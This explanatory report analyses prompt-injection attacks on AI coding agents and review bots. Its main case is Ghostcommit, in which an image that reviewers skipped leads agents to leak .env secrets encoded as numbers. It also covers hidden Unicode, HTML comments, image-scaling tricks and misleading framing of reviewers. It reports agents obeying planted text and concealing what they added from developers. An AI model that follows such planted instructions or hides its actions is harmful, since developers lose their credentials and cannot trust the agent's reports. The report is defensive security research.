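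Deleting the original file may not remove every copy of its guidance. Claude Code's /init command, which creates a starting CLAUDE.md, incorporates relevant parts of existing Cursor and Copilot instructions. Its /import command can append a copy of AGENTS.md to CLAUDE.md. If either command copies planted text, the copy remains after the original is deleted and appears to come from the developer who ran the command. Claude Code also stores notes on the developer's machine for future sessions. Planted guidance could in principle end up in those notes, although Anthropic says Claude does not record what it can work out from the code or what CLAUDE.md already covers.

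The delay makes an investigation harder. Claude Code can log which instruction files it loaded, when and why, and Codex's logs can also show which ones were active. These records help if the planted text was in an instruction file. If the text was in an image the agent opened as part of its task, an investigator would need the session's record of tool use to find it.

An attack can happen before the merge. A maintainer may download the proposed branch and ask an agent to test it, or a vendor's automatic repair feature may start an agent on that branch. Either agent can read the skipped content while the pull request is still open, and rejecting the pull request later would not undo what the agent did.

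### The argument for danger, premise by premise

The gap between what review bots and coding agents read is dangerous when five conditions hold: outsiders can add content to a project, the review bot passes that content without reading it, the project treats the pass as covering the whole change, a coding agent later takes the content as guidance, and that agent has access worth abusing. An attack needs all five, so reliably preventing any one of them would stop it.

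Public projects routinely accept pull requests from strangers, so outsiders can often add content. An attacker has reason to add an image instead of malicious code, because the reviewer looks for malicious changes in code but may never open the image. That reason is weaker in a company's private repository, where usually only staff can submit changes. An attacker would then need a stolen account, a dishonest employee, or an agent that picks up planted text elsewhere and writes it into the project.

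Whether the review bot skips a file's content depends on the product and its settings. A bot that reads images closes this gap for images, though perhaps not for other file types. Even a bot that skips an image may see the sentence in AGENTS.md that points to it, and could flag the use of a picture to give an agent instructions. But documentation often refers to screenshots. In the worked example, the sentence is about date formats, which gives the bot little reason to flag it, and the agent might have opened the screenshot without it.

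The attack can work even if nobody believes the bot read the screenshot, as long as nobody examines it before the merge. Vendors do not claim that a clean review covers files their bots skipped, most bot reviews do not count as approvals by default, and OWASP tells teams not to treat AI approval as a substitute for human review. But Git merges a pull request as a whole, so a maintainer who accepts the source code also accepts the screenshot unless someone changes the pull request. OWASP describes how people reviewing an agent's work concentrate on the change they requested and miss edits to other files. A maintainer who carefully checks the date calculation could miss the screenshot in the same way.

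It is harder to show that an agent will treat the content as guidance. The agent may never open the file, and a model may find an instruction in a picture suspicious, especially if it has nothing to do with the developer's request. Instruction files can help the attacker by presenting the picture as part of the project's normal process. There is evidence that agents often obey planted text. Endor Labs' *Prompt Injection Against Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study that tested 314 attack payloads against Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which the success rate for running malicious commands was as high as 84% with automatic approval switched on. Endor Labs sells protection against such attacks, however, and the figure is weak evidence of whether a model would trust the same text in an image.

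An attack could succeed even if agents rarely follow the planted text, because the text remains available to every later session. If each session has a probability q of following it, and sessions are independent, the probability that at least one of n sessions follows it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1% and 200 sessions, this is about 87%. Real sessions are not independent. A model that refuses the text once will probably refuse it in similar sessions, so the true probability could be much lower. But a change of model or harness gives the attacker another chance.

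Finally, the agent needs access that an attacker would want. An agent in a temporary environment with no secrets or network connection can do limited damage, and confirmation prompts give the developer a chance to stop it. But many agents run on developers' own computers with automatic approval switched on. Listing a .env file in .gitignore keeps it out of the repository, but OWASP points out that AI tools can still open it because they read the computer's files directly. An agent without secrets can usually still edit the project's code and could introduce a vulnerability, but its changes would appear in a new diff, giving a reviewer another chance to catch the attack.

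## Ghostcommit: instructions placed in an image that reviewers skipped

Ghostcommit is a demonstration attack that combines most of these conditions. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on 11 July 2026, according to *AI Security Incident Case*, a write-up by the security company NSFOCUS. They work in the university's ASSET Research Group, which looks for vulnerabilities in hardware and software.

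In Ghostcommit, AI review bots passed a pull request containing an image, but the instructions in the image never reached them. A coding agent later opened the image and copied out the developer's secrets. News reports often describe the attack as a way of tricking AI reviewers. Rankiteo, a company that publishes cybersecurity ratings, even mistakenly attributes the theft to the reviewers in the headline of its summary, *CodeRabbit and GitHub*.

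### The version the reviewers caught and the version they passed

The researchers first wrote the attack in plain text, as a pull request that openly told coding agents to leak the project's .env file. Bugbot and CodeRabbit both caught it before the merge and rated it high severity, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

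The researchers then split the attack between two files. In AGENTS.md, they put an instruction that looked like an ordinary coding convention, directing agents to take a fixed value for the code from an image in the documentation folder. The image contained the harmful instructions, written as text, to read .env and convert its contents to numbers. CodeRabbit's default filter excluded the image, and Bugbot returned no findings.

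Bugbot's model probably did not open the image before returning an empty review, although it could have, since the bot can call tools to look beyond the diff. Rankiteo reports that the image passed review even when its text openly described the attack as a malicious prompt injection. Bugbot rated the plain-text version as high severity, so it would probably have flagged that image if it had read it.

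The researchers left the text readable to anyone who opened the image, whereas some other image attacks hide it from people. NSFOCUS explains that human reviewers typically don't open images in a pull request.

Current models can also read such pictures. Cursor makes both Bugbot, which let an image of this kind through review, and a coding agent that read one and followed its instructions in the tests. NSFOCUS concludes that the models were capable enough and that the toolmakers had left images out of the review.

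The image may not be the only reason the split version passed review. That version also put milder text in AGENTS.md, which the bots could read in the diff and did not flag.

The researchers could isolate the effect of the image by keeping the mild reference in AGENTS.md and moving the harmful instructions from the image to a separate text file. The bots would probably flag this version too, judging by how they treated the first one.

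### From the merge to the leak

The text in the image has an effect only if an agent reads it and complies, so merging the file does nothing by itself. *Ghostcommit* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Hyrax, calls such PNG files "executable" in its headline, but a computer doesn't run a PNG, and displaying one does no harm.

The instructions in the image can take effect when a developer asks a coding agent for something unrelated, such as a module for tracking tokens in Rankiteo's example. The agent follows the convention in AGENTS.md, opens the image, reads .env, and writes the file's contents into the new module as a list of whole numbers. It labels the list as a record of the code's origin, so the numbers appear to have a purpose. Once the developer publishes the commit, the attacker copies the numbers and converts them back to text.

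Ghostcommit doesn't require the agent to have internet access. In many data-theft attacks, the agent has to send the secrets to an outside server, and a firewall or a confirmation prompt can block that step. In Ghostcommit, the agent reads one local file and writes another, which is normal in programming, and the developer exposes the secrets by publishing the code.

However, the attacker must be able to see the new code. A stranger could collect secrets from an open-source project this way but normally not from a company's private repository. The attacker also gains little if the developer's .env file contains only test credentials.

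A second review might catch the leak. The new module will often go through its own pull request, and this time the diff contains the evidence as text, in a long list of numbers with no clear use. Cyber Security News describes the code from one run as looking routine in review, but reports no test of whether Bugbot or CodeRabbit would flag it. On a public repository, that review may come too late, because anyone can see a pull request as soon as the developer opens it. Somebody may copy the numbers before they are deleted, so the owner would have to replace every credential in the file.

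### Why secret scanners miss the numbers

A secret scanner searches code for text that looks like a credential. Some rules match the fixed prefix a company gives its API keys, and others match a word such as "password" followed by a value.

Suppose that a project's .env file contains the harmless line `COLOUR=teal`, and that a scanner flags the word COLOUR whenever an equals sign follows it. Computers store each character as a number. In ASCII, the standard code for English text, a capital C is 67, a capital O is 79 and the equals sign is 61. Converted one character at a time, the line becomes:

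`(67, 79, 76, 79, 85, 82, 61, 116, 101, 97, 108)`

Anyone can convert the list back to the original line with an ASCII table. But the scanner compares its rule with the characters in the file, which are now digits, commas and spaces. The word COLOUR is no longer there, so the rule finds no match. A rule that looks for long random-looking strings would probably miss the list too, because small numbers separated by commas look like ordinary data.

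Neither Rankiteo nor Cyber Security News names the scanners that failed, but the same reasoning applies to any scanner that doesn't decode numbers. A scanner that turned number lists back into text before checking them would catch this encoding but miss many others.

In one run, Cursor with Claude Sonnet produced a list of 311 numbers on the first try, and the list decoded exactly to the whole .env file. At one number per character, the file was perhaps eight or ten short lines, enough for API keys, database addresses and cloud credentials. Real .env files can be much longer, and a list of several thousand numbers would be easier for a reviewer to notice.

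### Which tools and models leaked the secrets

The researchers tested the coding tools Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code. Cyber Security News counts eleven pairings of tool and model but names only the ten in this table. Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Anthropic's models, Gemini is Google's, GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's and Composer-2 is Cursor's. A dash means the article gives no result for that pairing.

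| Model | Cursor | Antigravity | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Leaked (version 4.6) | Leaked (version not given) | Refused (version 4.6) |
| Claude Opus | – | Wrote the secrets, then deleted them (version not given) | Refused (version 4.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | Refused |
| GPT-5.5 | Leaked | – | – |
| Composer-2 | Leaked | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Leaked | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | Leaked | – |

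With Opus under Antigravity, the agent converted the secrets to numbers and wrote them into the code, then recognised the request as a manipulation and removed them before it finished the task. However, the secrets were briefly in a source file, and a tool that automatically saves or commits every change could have kept a copy.

Cyber Security News gives only one overall outcome for each pairing, so the results don't show how often each one leaks. This matters most for the pairings that refused. A pairing that leaked 26% of the time would still refuse every time in about one of every twenty series of ten tests. A developer who uses an agent every day would soon exceed ten sessions.

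### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Sonnet 4.6 leaked the secrets under Cursor and refused under Claude Code, although the same trained model ran in both. This is the best evidence that the harness matters. Across the table, the harness predicts the outcome better than the model. Cursor leaked the secrets with models from three companies, while Claude Code refused with all three of the models named.

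NSFOCUS goes further and concludes that the security design of the tools matters more than the alignment of the models, meaning how well training has made them behave as intended. The results don't support such a general ranking. All the named Claude Code runs used Anthropic's models, so they can't show whether Claude Code would also have stopped GPT-5.5 or Gemini. Cursor and Antigravity behaved much alike, so the apparent effect of the harness comes almost entirely from Claude Code. The model also seems to matter, since under Antigravity, Opus removed the secrets and Sonnet did not.

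In some cases, Claude Code may also have appeared to refuse because the model never received the convention that pointed to the image. The attack depended on AGENTS.md, which Claude Code did not yet load by itself in July 2026, unless a CLAUDE.md in the test project imported it. Cyber Security News writes that Opus "never engaged with the convention" under Claude Code, which could mean either that the file didn't load or that the model ignored it. NSFOCUS, however, describes an explicit refusal, which would require the model to have read the instruction.

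Which explanation is correct matters to developers now because on 18 September Claude Code began to use AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. If Claude Code's models read the instructions and rejected them, they might do so again. If the file simply didn't load, Claude Code may have lost that protection. The researchers could settle the question by putting the same convention in whichever file each tool loads automatically and rerunning the tests.

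Even if every refusal was genuine, the tests don't show which part of the harness caused it, so a vendor that wanted Claude Code's result couldn't tell what to copy. One possible cause is that Claude Code gives instruction files less authority than Cursor does, so a model might question them more readily. The vendors' standing instructions also differ, and the tools' restrictions on opening files such as .env may differ too.

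Tests by others suggest that neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Code is safe in general. DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, reported that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and two OpenAI models were susceptible to instructions in images from a public repository, according to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026). In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. IT-Online gives no success rates. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text in a library's source code led Claude Code to run an attacker's code during a security check.

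DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, says that models which would refuse an attack in text complied when the same kind of instruction was in an image. If he is right, this would help explain Ghostcommit, because an image would both escape the reviewer and make the coding agent more willing to comply. The published accounts of Ghostcommit aren't enough to confirm this, because they report the plain-text version only for the reviewers. To test it, the researchers would also have to give the coding agents the full instructions as text in AGENTS.md and see whether more of them refused.

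DeepKeep's work also casts doubt on a smaller claim, made by NSFOCUS, that Ghostcommit is the first practical attack to combine instructions in images with an attack on the software supply chain. IT-Online had reported DeepKeep's attack nine days before Ghostcommit was disclosed, and that attack also used an image in a public repository to put a weakness into somebody else's software. Ghostcommit adds the comparison with review bots, which shows how such an image could get through a project's checks.

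### The survey of unreviewed merges

The ASSET researchers also examined 6,480 pull requests from the previous 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of the merged requests, 73% had reached the default branch, the project's main version, without substantive review by a person or a bot.

The 73% of merges that get no review are a different problem from the one Ghostcommit demonstrates. An attacker doesn't need an image when nobody reviews the pull request, because the plain-text version that Bugbot and CodeRabbit caught would also get into the project. The image helps an attacker only in the other 27% of merges, and only when none of the reviewers opens it.

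NSFOCUS presents Bugbot and CodeRabbit as filling this review gap. However, the 73% figure covers merges that received no substantive review from either a person or a bot. More bot reviews of the existing kind would have stopped the plain-text attack on some of these projects, but the split version would still have passed.

Even if nobody reviews the merge, hiding the instructions in an image could keep the attack in the project for longer. A developer who read AGENTS.md a month later would recognise a plain-text instruction to leak secrets, but might see nothing wrong with a reference to an image.

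The 73% figure is hard to interpret because neither NSFOCUS nor Rankiteo explains what the researchers counted as substantive review. Approvals without comments are the hardest to classify, since the reviewer may have studied every line and found nothing to criticise, or may have approved the change without looking. Graphite, a company that sells code-review tools, found in data starting in January 2023 that 49% of merged pull requests were approved without any comments. Whether the researchers counted such approvals as review could therefore change the figure greatly.

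The accounts also don't separate pull requests by outsiders from those by maintainers, the people who run a project. A maintainer who merges their own work without review adds to the 73%, but that doesn't let a stranger add code. Strangers need someone with the right permissions to accept their changes, and maintainers have good reason to check those changes more carefully.

The share of merged pull requests that go unreviewed could be much higher overall than among outsiders. As an invented example, suppose that 800 of every 1,000 merged pull requests come from maintainers and 200 from outsiders. If 85% of the maintainers' merges and 25% of the outsiders' had no proper review, the total would be 680 + 50 = 730, or 73%. The true figure for outsiders could be lower or higher than 25%.

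The survey also doesn't measure how often projects merge outsiders' pull requests. Its percentage covers only merged pull requests, so a project that rejects nearly every change from outsiders could still have a high share of unreviewed merges. A better measure of an attacker's chances would be the share of all outsiders' pull requests that projects merge without review, preferably counting only those that add an instruction file.

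The sample may be unusual as well. It averages fewer than 22 pull requests per repository over 90 days, or about one every four days. This seems low for some of the most active projects on GitHub, so the researchers may have included only some of each project's pull requests. Very active projects may also merge more routine updates from automated tools, which people tend to approve with little scrutiny. The survey is good evidence that a great deal of code enters busy projects without much discussion, but it can't show how likely a Ghostcommit attack is to succeed.

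### What the demonstration left out

Ghostcommit tested the programs in the chain but not the people who might have stopped the attack. The researchers prepared the pull request and planted the secrets themselves. No independent maintainer had to decide whether to accept a new AGENTS.md and an image from a stranger, and no developer with real credentials had to decide whether to publish a module containing hundreds of unexplained numbers. A new instruction file from an unknown contributor is unusual, and a careful maintainer would at least ask why the project needs it.

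The clean reviews also came from only two bots, CodeRabbit and Bugbot. Rankiteo's headline mentions GitHub, but the results it describes include no test of Copilot's reviewer. GitHub does not name PNG files among Copilot's exclusions, so we can't assume the same results for Copilot. A bot may also behave differently on a large pull request or when its prompt includes a team's own review rules.

### Vendors' replies and use in real attacks

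Rankiteo reports that the researchers informed the affected vendors, but it includes no replies from them. CodeRabbit probably still skips images. The researchers built a prototype review tool that reads images, and they published the attack and a decoder for the numbers so that defenders could study them.

Ghostcommit also doesn't fit the usual process for fixing vulnerabilities. Normally, a flaw in a product gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and the vendor releases a fix. NSFOCUS notes that Ghostcommit doesn't rely on any specific CVE. The attack exploits a combination of products, each of which can seem to be working as intended. CodeRabbit documents that it skips images, and a coding agent is supposed to follow a project's conventions. Each vendor could reasonably argue that another should make the fix.

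No real attack using Ghostcommit was publicly known by December 2026. The largest search for attacks on coding agents, Nakibly and Babo's *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), examined about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files on GitHub for text that the site doesn't display but an agent receives. It found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, or about one in every 3.3 million items, and four more in README files. It would not have found a Ghostcommit attack, because it didn't cover images or AGENTS.md files, and the description of a Ghostcommit pull request could be completely ordinary.

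The census shows that some people who attack coding agents on public projects prepare carefully. In about one in five attacks, the attack text included the names of the target agent's real tools or output fields, which Nakibly and Babo take as a sign that the attacker had first read the project's automated workflow. A Ghostcommit attacker would need similar preparation, because the attack depends on which bot reviews the project and which agent its developers use.

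Researchers could still find past attacks by searching public code for lists of numbers that decode to credentials, then checking whether the same project has an instruction file that points to an image. Unless the owner has rewritten the project's history, the stolen secrets remain in its public commits as numbers, and the instruction file still refers to the image.

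## Text hidden inside files that are inspected

Anyone who opened Ghostcommit's image could read the instructions in it. Other attacks exploit differences in how programs parse a file, so a reviewer can open the file and still miss the instructions that the coding agent receives.

A person usually sees the page or picture that software renders from a file. A review tool works on whatever its harness extracts, such as the raw text of a diff or the words that text recognition finds in an image. The coding agent's model receives a third version, which the agent's own harness may have trimmed, converted or shrunk. The table compares these three versions for six hiding techniques.

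| Technique | What a person sees | What a review tool extracts | What the agent's model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters that change text direction | Text in a misleading order | Text in its stored order | Text in its stored order |
| Invisible characters | Nothing, or a general warning | Unusual characters that a search for ordinary words misses | Characters it may be able to decode |
| Lookalike letters | The expected letter | A different letter | A different letter |
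| Comments in a pull request description | Nothing | The comment, if the tool reads the raw text | The comment, unless the harness removes it |
| Images altered to change when shrunk | A harmless picture | Depends on the size the tool uses | A smaller picture with readable text |
| Faint or skewed text in an image | Little or nothing if the text is faint | Often no text | Text it may be able to read |

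### Characters that mislead or vanish on screen

Unicode is the standard that gives every character in the world's scripts a number. Because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, it includes invisible control characters that change the direction of displayed text. A compiler, which turns source code into a program, reads characters in the order the file stores them, regardless of how they are displayed. An attacker can use the control characters to make a working line of code look like part of a comment, or to make two parts of a line appear swapped.

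This attack became known as Trojan Source in 2021 and is catalogued as CVE-2021-42574. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a notice on any file that contains bidirectional Unicode characters. Other code hosts added similar notices, including VisualSVN Server from version 5.0, according to VisualSVN's *Unicode bidirectional control characters warning in the web interface*.

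A review bot should be harder to fool this way than a person, because a language model normally receives characters in their stored order, as the compiler does. The bot therefore reads the code that will run, but it still has to recognise that the code is harmful.

Invisible characters can also carry a message meant only for a model. One group of them, the Tags block, contains a counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, and these counterparts take up no space on screen. A capital C has the number 67, and its invisible counterpart has the number 917,504 + 67 = 917,571. A program can decode a message by subtracting 917,504 from each character's number, and some models can work out the text without a decoder.

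In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security showed how to attack coding agents with such characters. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, calls the attack the Rules File Backdoor. The researchers wrote a rule file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but also contained invisible instructions. When they asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, it added a script from a site the attacker controlled. Following the hidden instructions, the agent did not mention the script in its reply to the developer. The researchers demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

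Karliner's demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but he gives no success rates and did not test a review bot. A bot that received the rule file's raw text might have flagged the strange characters or treated the hidden instructions as guidance. A person approving the pull request on GitHub was less likely to notice the characters, because the site did not display them there either. But the added script was ordinary text, so a developer who read the new page's code could have found it.

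Cursor and GitHub both placed the responsibility on their users. Cursor concluded in March 2025 that the attack was not a vulnerability in its product, and did not change its view after Pillar sent further evidence. GitHub replied that users must review the suggestions they accept from Copilot. On 1 May, however, GitHub (2025) began warning about hidden Unicode text in files, noting that AI in particular could interpret such a file differently from how it looks. GitHub advises people to open the file in an editor that shows the hidden characters and check whether they are necessary.

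Neither of GitHub's warnings was designed for lookalike letters, which are visible but belong to another alphabet. A contributor to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, replaced an ordinary letter with a lookalike in a pull request. None of the project's reviewers or automated checks noticed, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue*. In a web address, a swap like this can send users to a different site. In *Detecting malicious Unicode*, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg (2025) reported that GitHub said it was working on a fix. Another code host, Gitea, already highlighted such letters. Stenberg writes that curl added an automated check of the text in every file.

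Lookalike characters can also change what code does. On the website of the code-comparison tool SemanticDiff, Michael Müller describes a loop that appears to scramble a password repeatedly. One letter in a variable's name is Cyrillic, so the program stores the result in a second variable and never uses it. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket gave no warning when he tried it, though his article is undated and any of them may have changed since. A review bot's model receives the Cyrillic letter as a different character, which is evidence a person lacks, but the bot could still read the two names as the same word.

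Invisible characters are rare in documentation and usually harmless. Nakibly and Babo found them in 1,777 of the two million READMEs they checked and decoded every instance by hand. Nearly all were parts of emoji, normal Persian or Arabic spelling, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Only one README used them to give instructions to visiting agents, mainly to praise a particular contributor's work. Maintainers who investigate a warning about hidden characters will therefore usually find nothing wrong, and may be tempted to ignore the next one. The study did not cover rule files, where a hidden instruction would have more influence over an agent.

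### Comments that disappear when rendered

HTML comments are a simpler and far more common way to hide text. Of the 107 repositories whose READMEs contained hidden text for AI systems, 105 used them. Markdown, the format of most READMEs and pull request descriptions, allows HTML comments. GitHub hides them on the rendered page, but they remain in the raw text, which most agents receive.

In July 2026, someone filed a bug report with the project for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The visible text described a problem with API keys, but a hidden comment instructed the project's AI agent for finding duplicate reports to expose an access token.

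GitHub hides a comment in a pull request description unless somebody opens the raw text. If the pull request adds the same comment to a Markdown file, the rendered document hides it but the line-by-line diff shows it, so a maintainer who reads the diff can catch it.

A README can also look different across sites. GitHub removes styling that would hide text, but package registries, documentation sites and code editor previews may keep it. Web pages can hide text in even more ways. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists tiny text, text in nearly the same colour as the background, and text behind another part of the page. An agent that follows a link from a README may receive all of this hidden text as plain text.

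Review bots can't treat every hidden comment as an attack. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments, even after removing the markers that GitHub apps leave automatically. They confirmed 43 attacks, about one for every 114,000 of these items. Most of the rest were notes to people, disabled text or markers for other software.

Some projects rely on hidden comments to control their AI tools. Two thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems that the researchers confirmed came from projects coordinating their own agents. Another 43 were requests for the project's AI reviewer, nearly always Copilot, to write its review in Japanese. One pull request to a pandas project contained a full work plan for an AI agent, which its author had marked as invisible to human reviewers. The plan was harmless, but it left people and agents working from different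 descriptions of the same change.

To see whether the 43 attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave each one to five current models in simulated versions of the targeted agents. The smallest OpenAI model in the test, gpt-5.6-luna, carried out all or part of the hidden instructions in eight cases. The other four models never did. When the researchers removed the comments and repeated the test, gpt-5.6-luna carried out none of the attacks, which shows that the hidden text had caused its behaviour.

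The test used one response for each combination of attack and model, with simulated tools, so it can't predict how often real agents would comply. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which counts as resisting the attack but also means it failed to do the legitimate task.

Of the 43 attacks, 34 were still online and unchanged on 10 November 2026, some of them in issues that maintainers had already closed. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues for background can still read the hidden comments.

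### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

An image can hide text because many AI systems shrink large pictures before sending them to the model. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a picture could look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions when shrunk. Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* names Kikimora Morozova and Suha Sabi Hussain as the lead researchers and traces the idea to 2020 work at TU Braunschweig on image scaling in general.

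The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour reduction, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. To reduce an image to a quarter of its width and height, a program divides it into blocks of four by four pixels and keeps one pixel from each block. An image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels is reduced to 512 by 512, which keeps 262,144 of the original 4,194,304 pixels, or 6.25%.

An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps when it shrinks an image can control the entire small version by changing only those pixels. At full size, the changed pixels are scattered among 15 times as many unchanged ones, and a person may see only slight speckling. In the small version, the changed pixels sit next to each other and form letters.

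Averaging makes this harder. If the program gave all 16 pixels in a block equal weight, changing one from black to white would brighten the result by only a sixteenth of the full range. The attacker would have to change many more pixels, which would make the text easier to see at full size. Two common methods, bilinear and bicubic reduction, blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the most weight. In an example by Trail of Bits, dark parts of a photograph turn red in the smaller version, and the hidden words appear in black.

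The attack has to match the target's software, since different programs can produce different results even when they use the same method. Before attacking a product, the researchers ran test patterns through it to work out how it reduced images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* reports successful attacks on these products:

- Google's Gemini CLI
- Gemini's web interface and its API, which the researchers reached through a separate command-line tool
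- Google's Vertex AI Studio
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- the AI agent Genspark

In the Gemini CLI attack, a user uploaded a picture and the agent sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The agent did not ask for confirmation because the default settings for Zapier, a connected service, approved every action automatically. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture but sent the model a smaller version, so the user would not have seen the problem on the screen.

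Trail of Bits did not report a fix from Google or Genspark, and it expected other products to have the same weakness. It did not test a review bot or plant an image in a repository, but a coding agent that shrinks a large screenshot from a repository performs the step the attack depends on.

Later research suggests that the effect depends heavily on how far the software shrinks the picture. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a different method, building words into the broad light and dark areas of detailed scenes such as foliage and woven fabric, so that shrinking the picture removed the detail and left the words. They counted an attack as successful only if a model failed to find the words at 512 by 512 pixels but found them in the smaller version. The table gives the average for four models, including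 Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

| Size after reduction | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.60% |

At 64 by 64 pixels, an ordinary screenshot would be nearly useless to a developer, so a coding agent is unlikely to shrink images that far. When the researchers gave the pictures to web-browsing agents, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of runs. These figures don't apply directly to the Trail of Bits attack, which adjusts individual pixels for a particular program and can produce clear text at larger sizes.

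### Faint and distorted text

DeepKeep's July 2026 attack, InkJect, hides instructions in an image in one of two ways (DeepKeep, 2026). One uses text in almost the same colour as the background, such as white on white. The other skews the text, as if it were on a sign photographed from the side. Neither needs the software to shrink the picture. DeepKeep claims that the skewed text defeated scanners based on optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into characters, while the models could still read it.

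The explanation is plausible. Text that differs from its background by a few shades may look blank to a person, but the difference remains in the pixel values the model receives. No model could read the text if it were exactly the same white as the background. Many OCR programs first convert an image to pure black and white, which can erase such a small difference, and they often expect letters to sit in straight, level lines.

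The only published evidence for InkJect is DeepKeep's own account. The company says success rates varied between the four models it found susceptible, but it doesn't give the rates, the number of attempts or the names of the OCR scanners. IT-Online says DeepKeep informed OpenAI and Anthropic but reports no response from either.

DeepKeep is also wrong to claim that hardly any academic research exists on this kind of attack. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) cites several earlier studies of instructions in images. In one of them, Balakrishnan and colleagues linked an attack's success to text size and image quality. This suggests that hiding the text makes an attack less likely to succeed, because fainter or more distorted text is also harder for the model to read.

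Independent tests support the narrower claim that OCR gives incomplete protection. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), a second model, GPT-5-mini, transcribed each image and left out anything that looked like an injected instruction. The main model then received both the filtered transcript and the original image. The attacks still succeeded 38%, 19% and 46% of the time on the three models tested. The researchers had not adapted their images to this defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

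Some images can convey instructions without containing any text. NVIDIA's security researchers used picture puzzles, such as a printer, a waving person and a globe to represent a program that prints "hello world". Even a perfect OCR scanner would find no words in such an image, but a model may understand the puzzle.

### What a reviewer gains by opening images

The obvious response to Ghostcommit is to have review bots open images, which would probably stop the attack in its published form. Attackers would then have to hide the text from the reviewer while keeping it readable for the agent, which takes more skill and more knowledge of the target's tools.

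But opening the image helps only if the reviewer sees the same picture as the agent. Suppose a review bot reduces a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel image to half its width and height, and the coding agent reduces the same image to a quarter. Both use nearest-neighbour reduction, and the attacker has altered only the pixels that the agent keeps. Under one common convention for choosing pixels, the bot keeps none of the altered ones, so its picture looks clean. Under another, a quarter of the pixels in the bot's picture are altered, and the text may be faintly visible.

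Different developers may use different agents on the same project, and those agents may change after the merge, so the bot can't solve this by copying one agent's settings. It could instead check whether each image's content stays the same at several sizes. Zhao and colleagues tested a detector of this kind on their own attack. It cut the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attackers adapted their images to it once. The detector rejected none of the harmless images used for comparison.

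A project could avoid the scaling problem by accepting only images small enough that its agents don't need to shrink them. The reviewer and the agent would then start from the same pixels. This follows Trail of Bits' advice to limit upload sizes instead of shrinking images afterwards. If a system does shrink images, the company recommends showing people the version the model receives.

The reviewer and the agent can read the same picture differently. A bot that receives only an OCR transcript could miss InkJect's skewed text or NVIDIA's puzzles, and a weaker model might miss faint letters that the agent's model can read. The reviewer therefore needs the picture itself and a model at least as good at reading images as the agent's.

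## Steering a reviewer's verdict through text it does read

A review bot that opens every file can still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the contributor of the date fix also deletes a check that rejects overlong dates, allowing an attacker to crash the program. The deleted lines are in the diff, so the bot receives them.

The contributor could plant a command, such as a code comment telling the reviewer to approve the change. Or they could use misleading framing, a false account of the change that contains no command. For example, they might write in the description that another part of the program already checks the length.

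An attacker can use a command to replace the reviewer's task, or use framing to give the reviewer false evidence for the same task. A filter has some chance of spotting a command, because contributors rarely write orders to reviewers in code comments. A false comment that a length is checked elsewhere is harder to filter, because it looks exactly like the true ones that honest contributors often write. The reviewer can tell whether it is true only by looking for the other check.

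### Claims the reviewer cannot check

Melo and colleagues built SEVRA-Bench to test misleading framing. They combined 150 reversed security fixes with 15 cover stories to make 2,250 pull requests. They first tested these on two cheap reviewers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, and discarded those that both rejected. They then gave the remaining 1,062 to eight review agents, which could search the repository but whose prompt did not mention security.

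Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the hardest to mislead, followed by Zhipu AI's GLM-5. The weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests when the description claimed that colleagues had already approved the change or that another package required it. They rejected more than half when the contributor presented the change as a security improvement, probably because the diff visibly removed a protection.

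The most effective stories relied on evidence that the reviewer could not see. When a description mentioned new tests, GPT-5.4-nano often looked for them, found none and rejected the change. It could not check a claim about an earlier discussion this way, because the discussion did not exist in the repository or anywhere else. GLM-5 did worst against claims of prior approval. Of the changes it approved on that basis, it rejected more than 80% when the same code came with other stories, so it could often recognise the problem.

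The agents could verify other claims with some effort. For example, if a contributor said that a deleted check duplicated one elsewhere, the agent could search the code for the other one. The agents often repeated the contributor's explanation and approved the change without searching.

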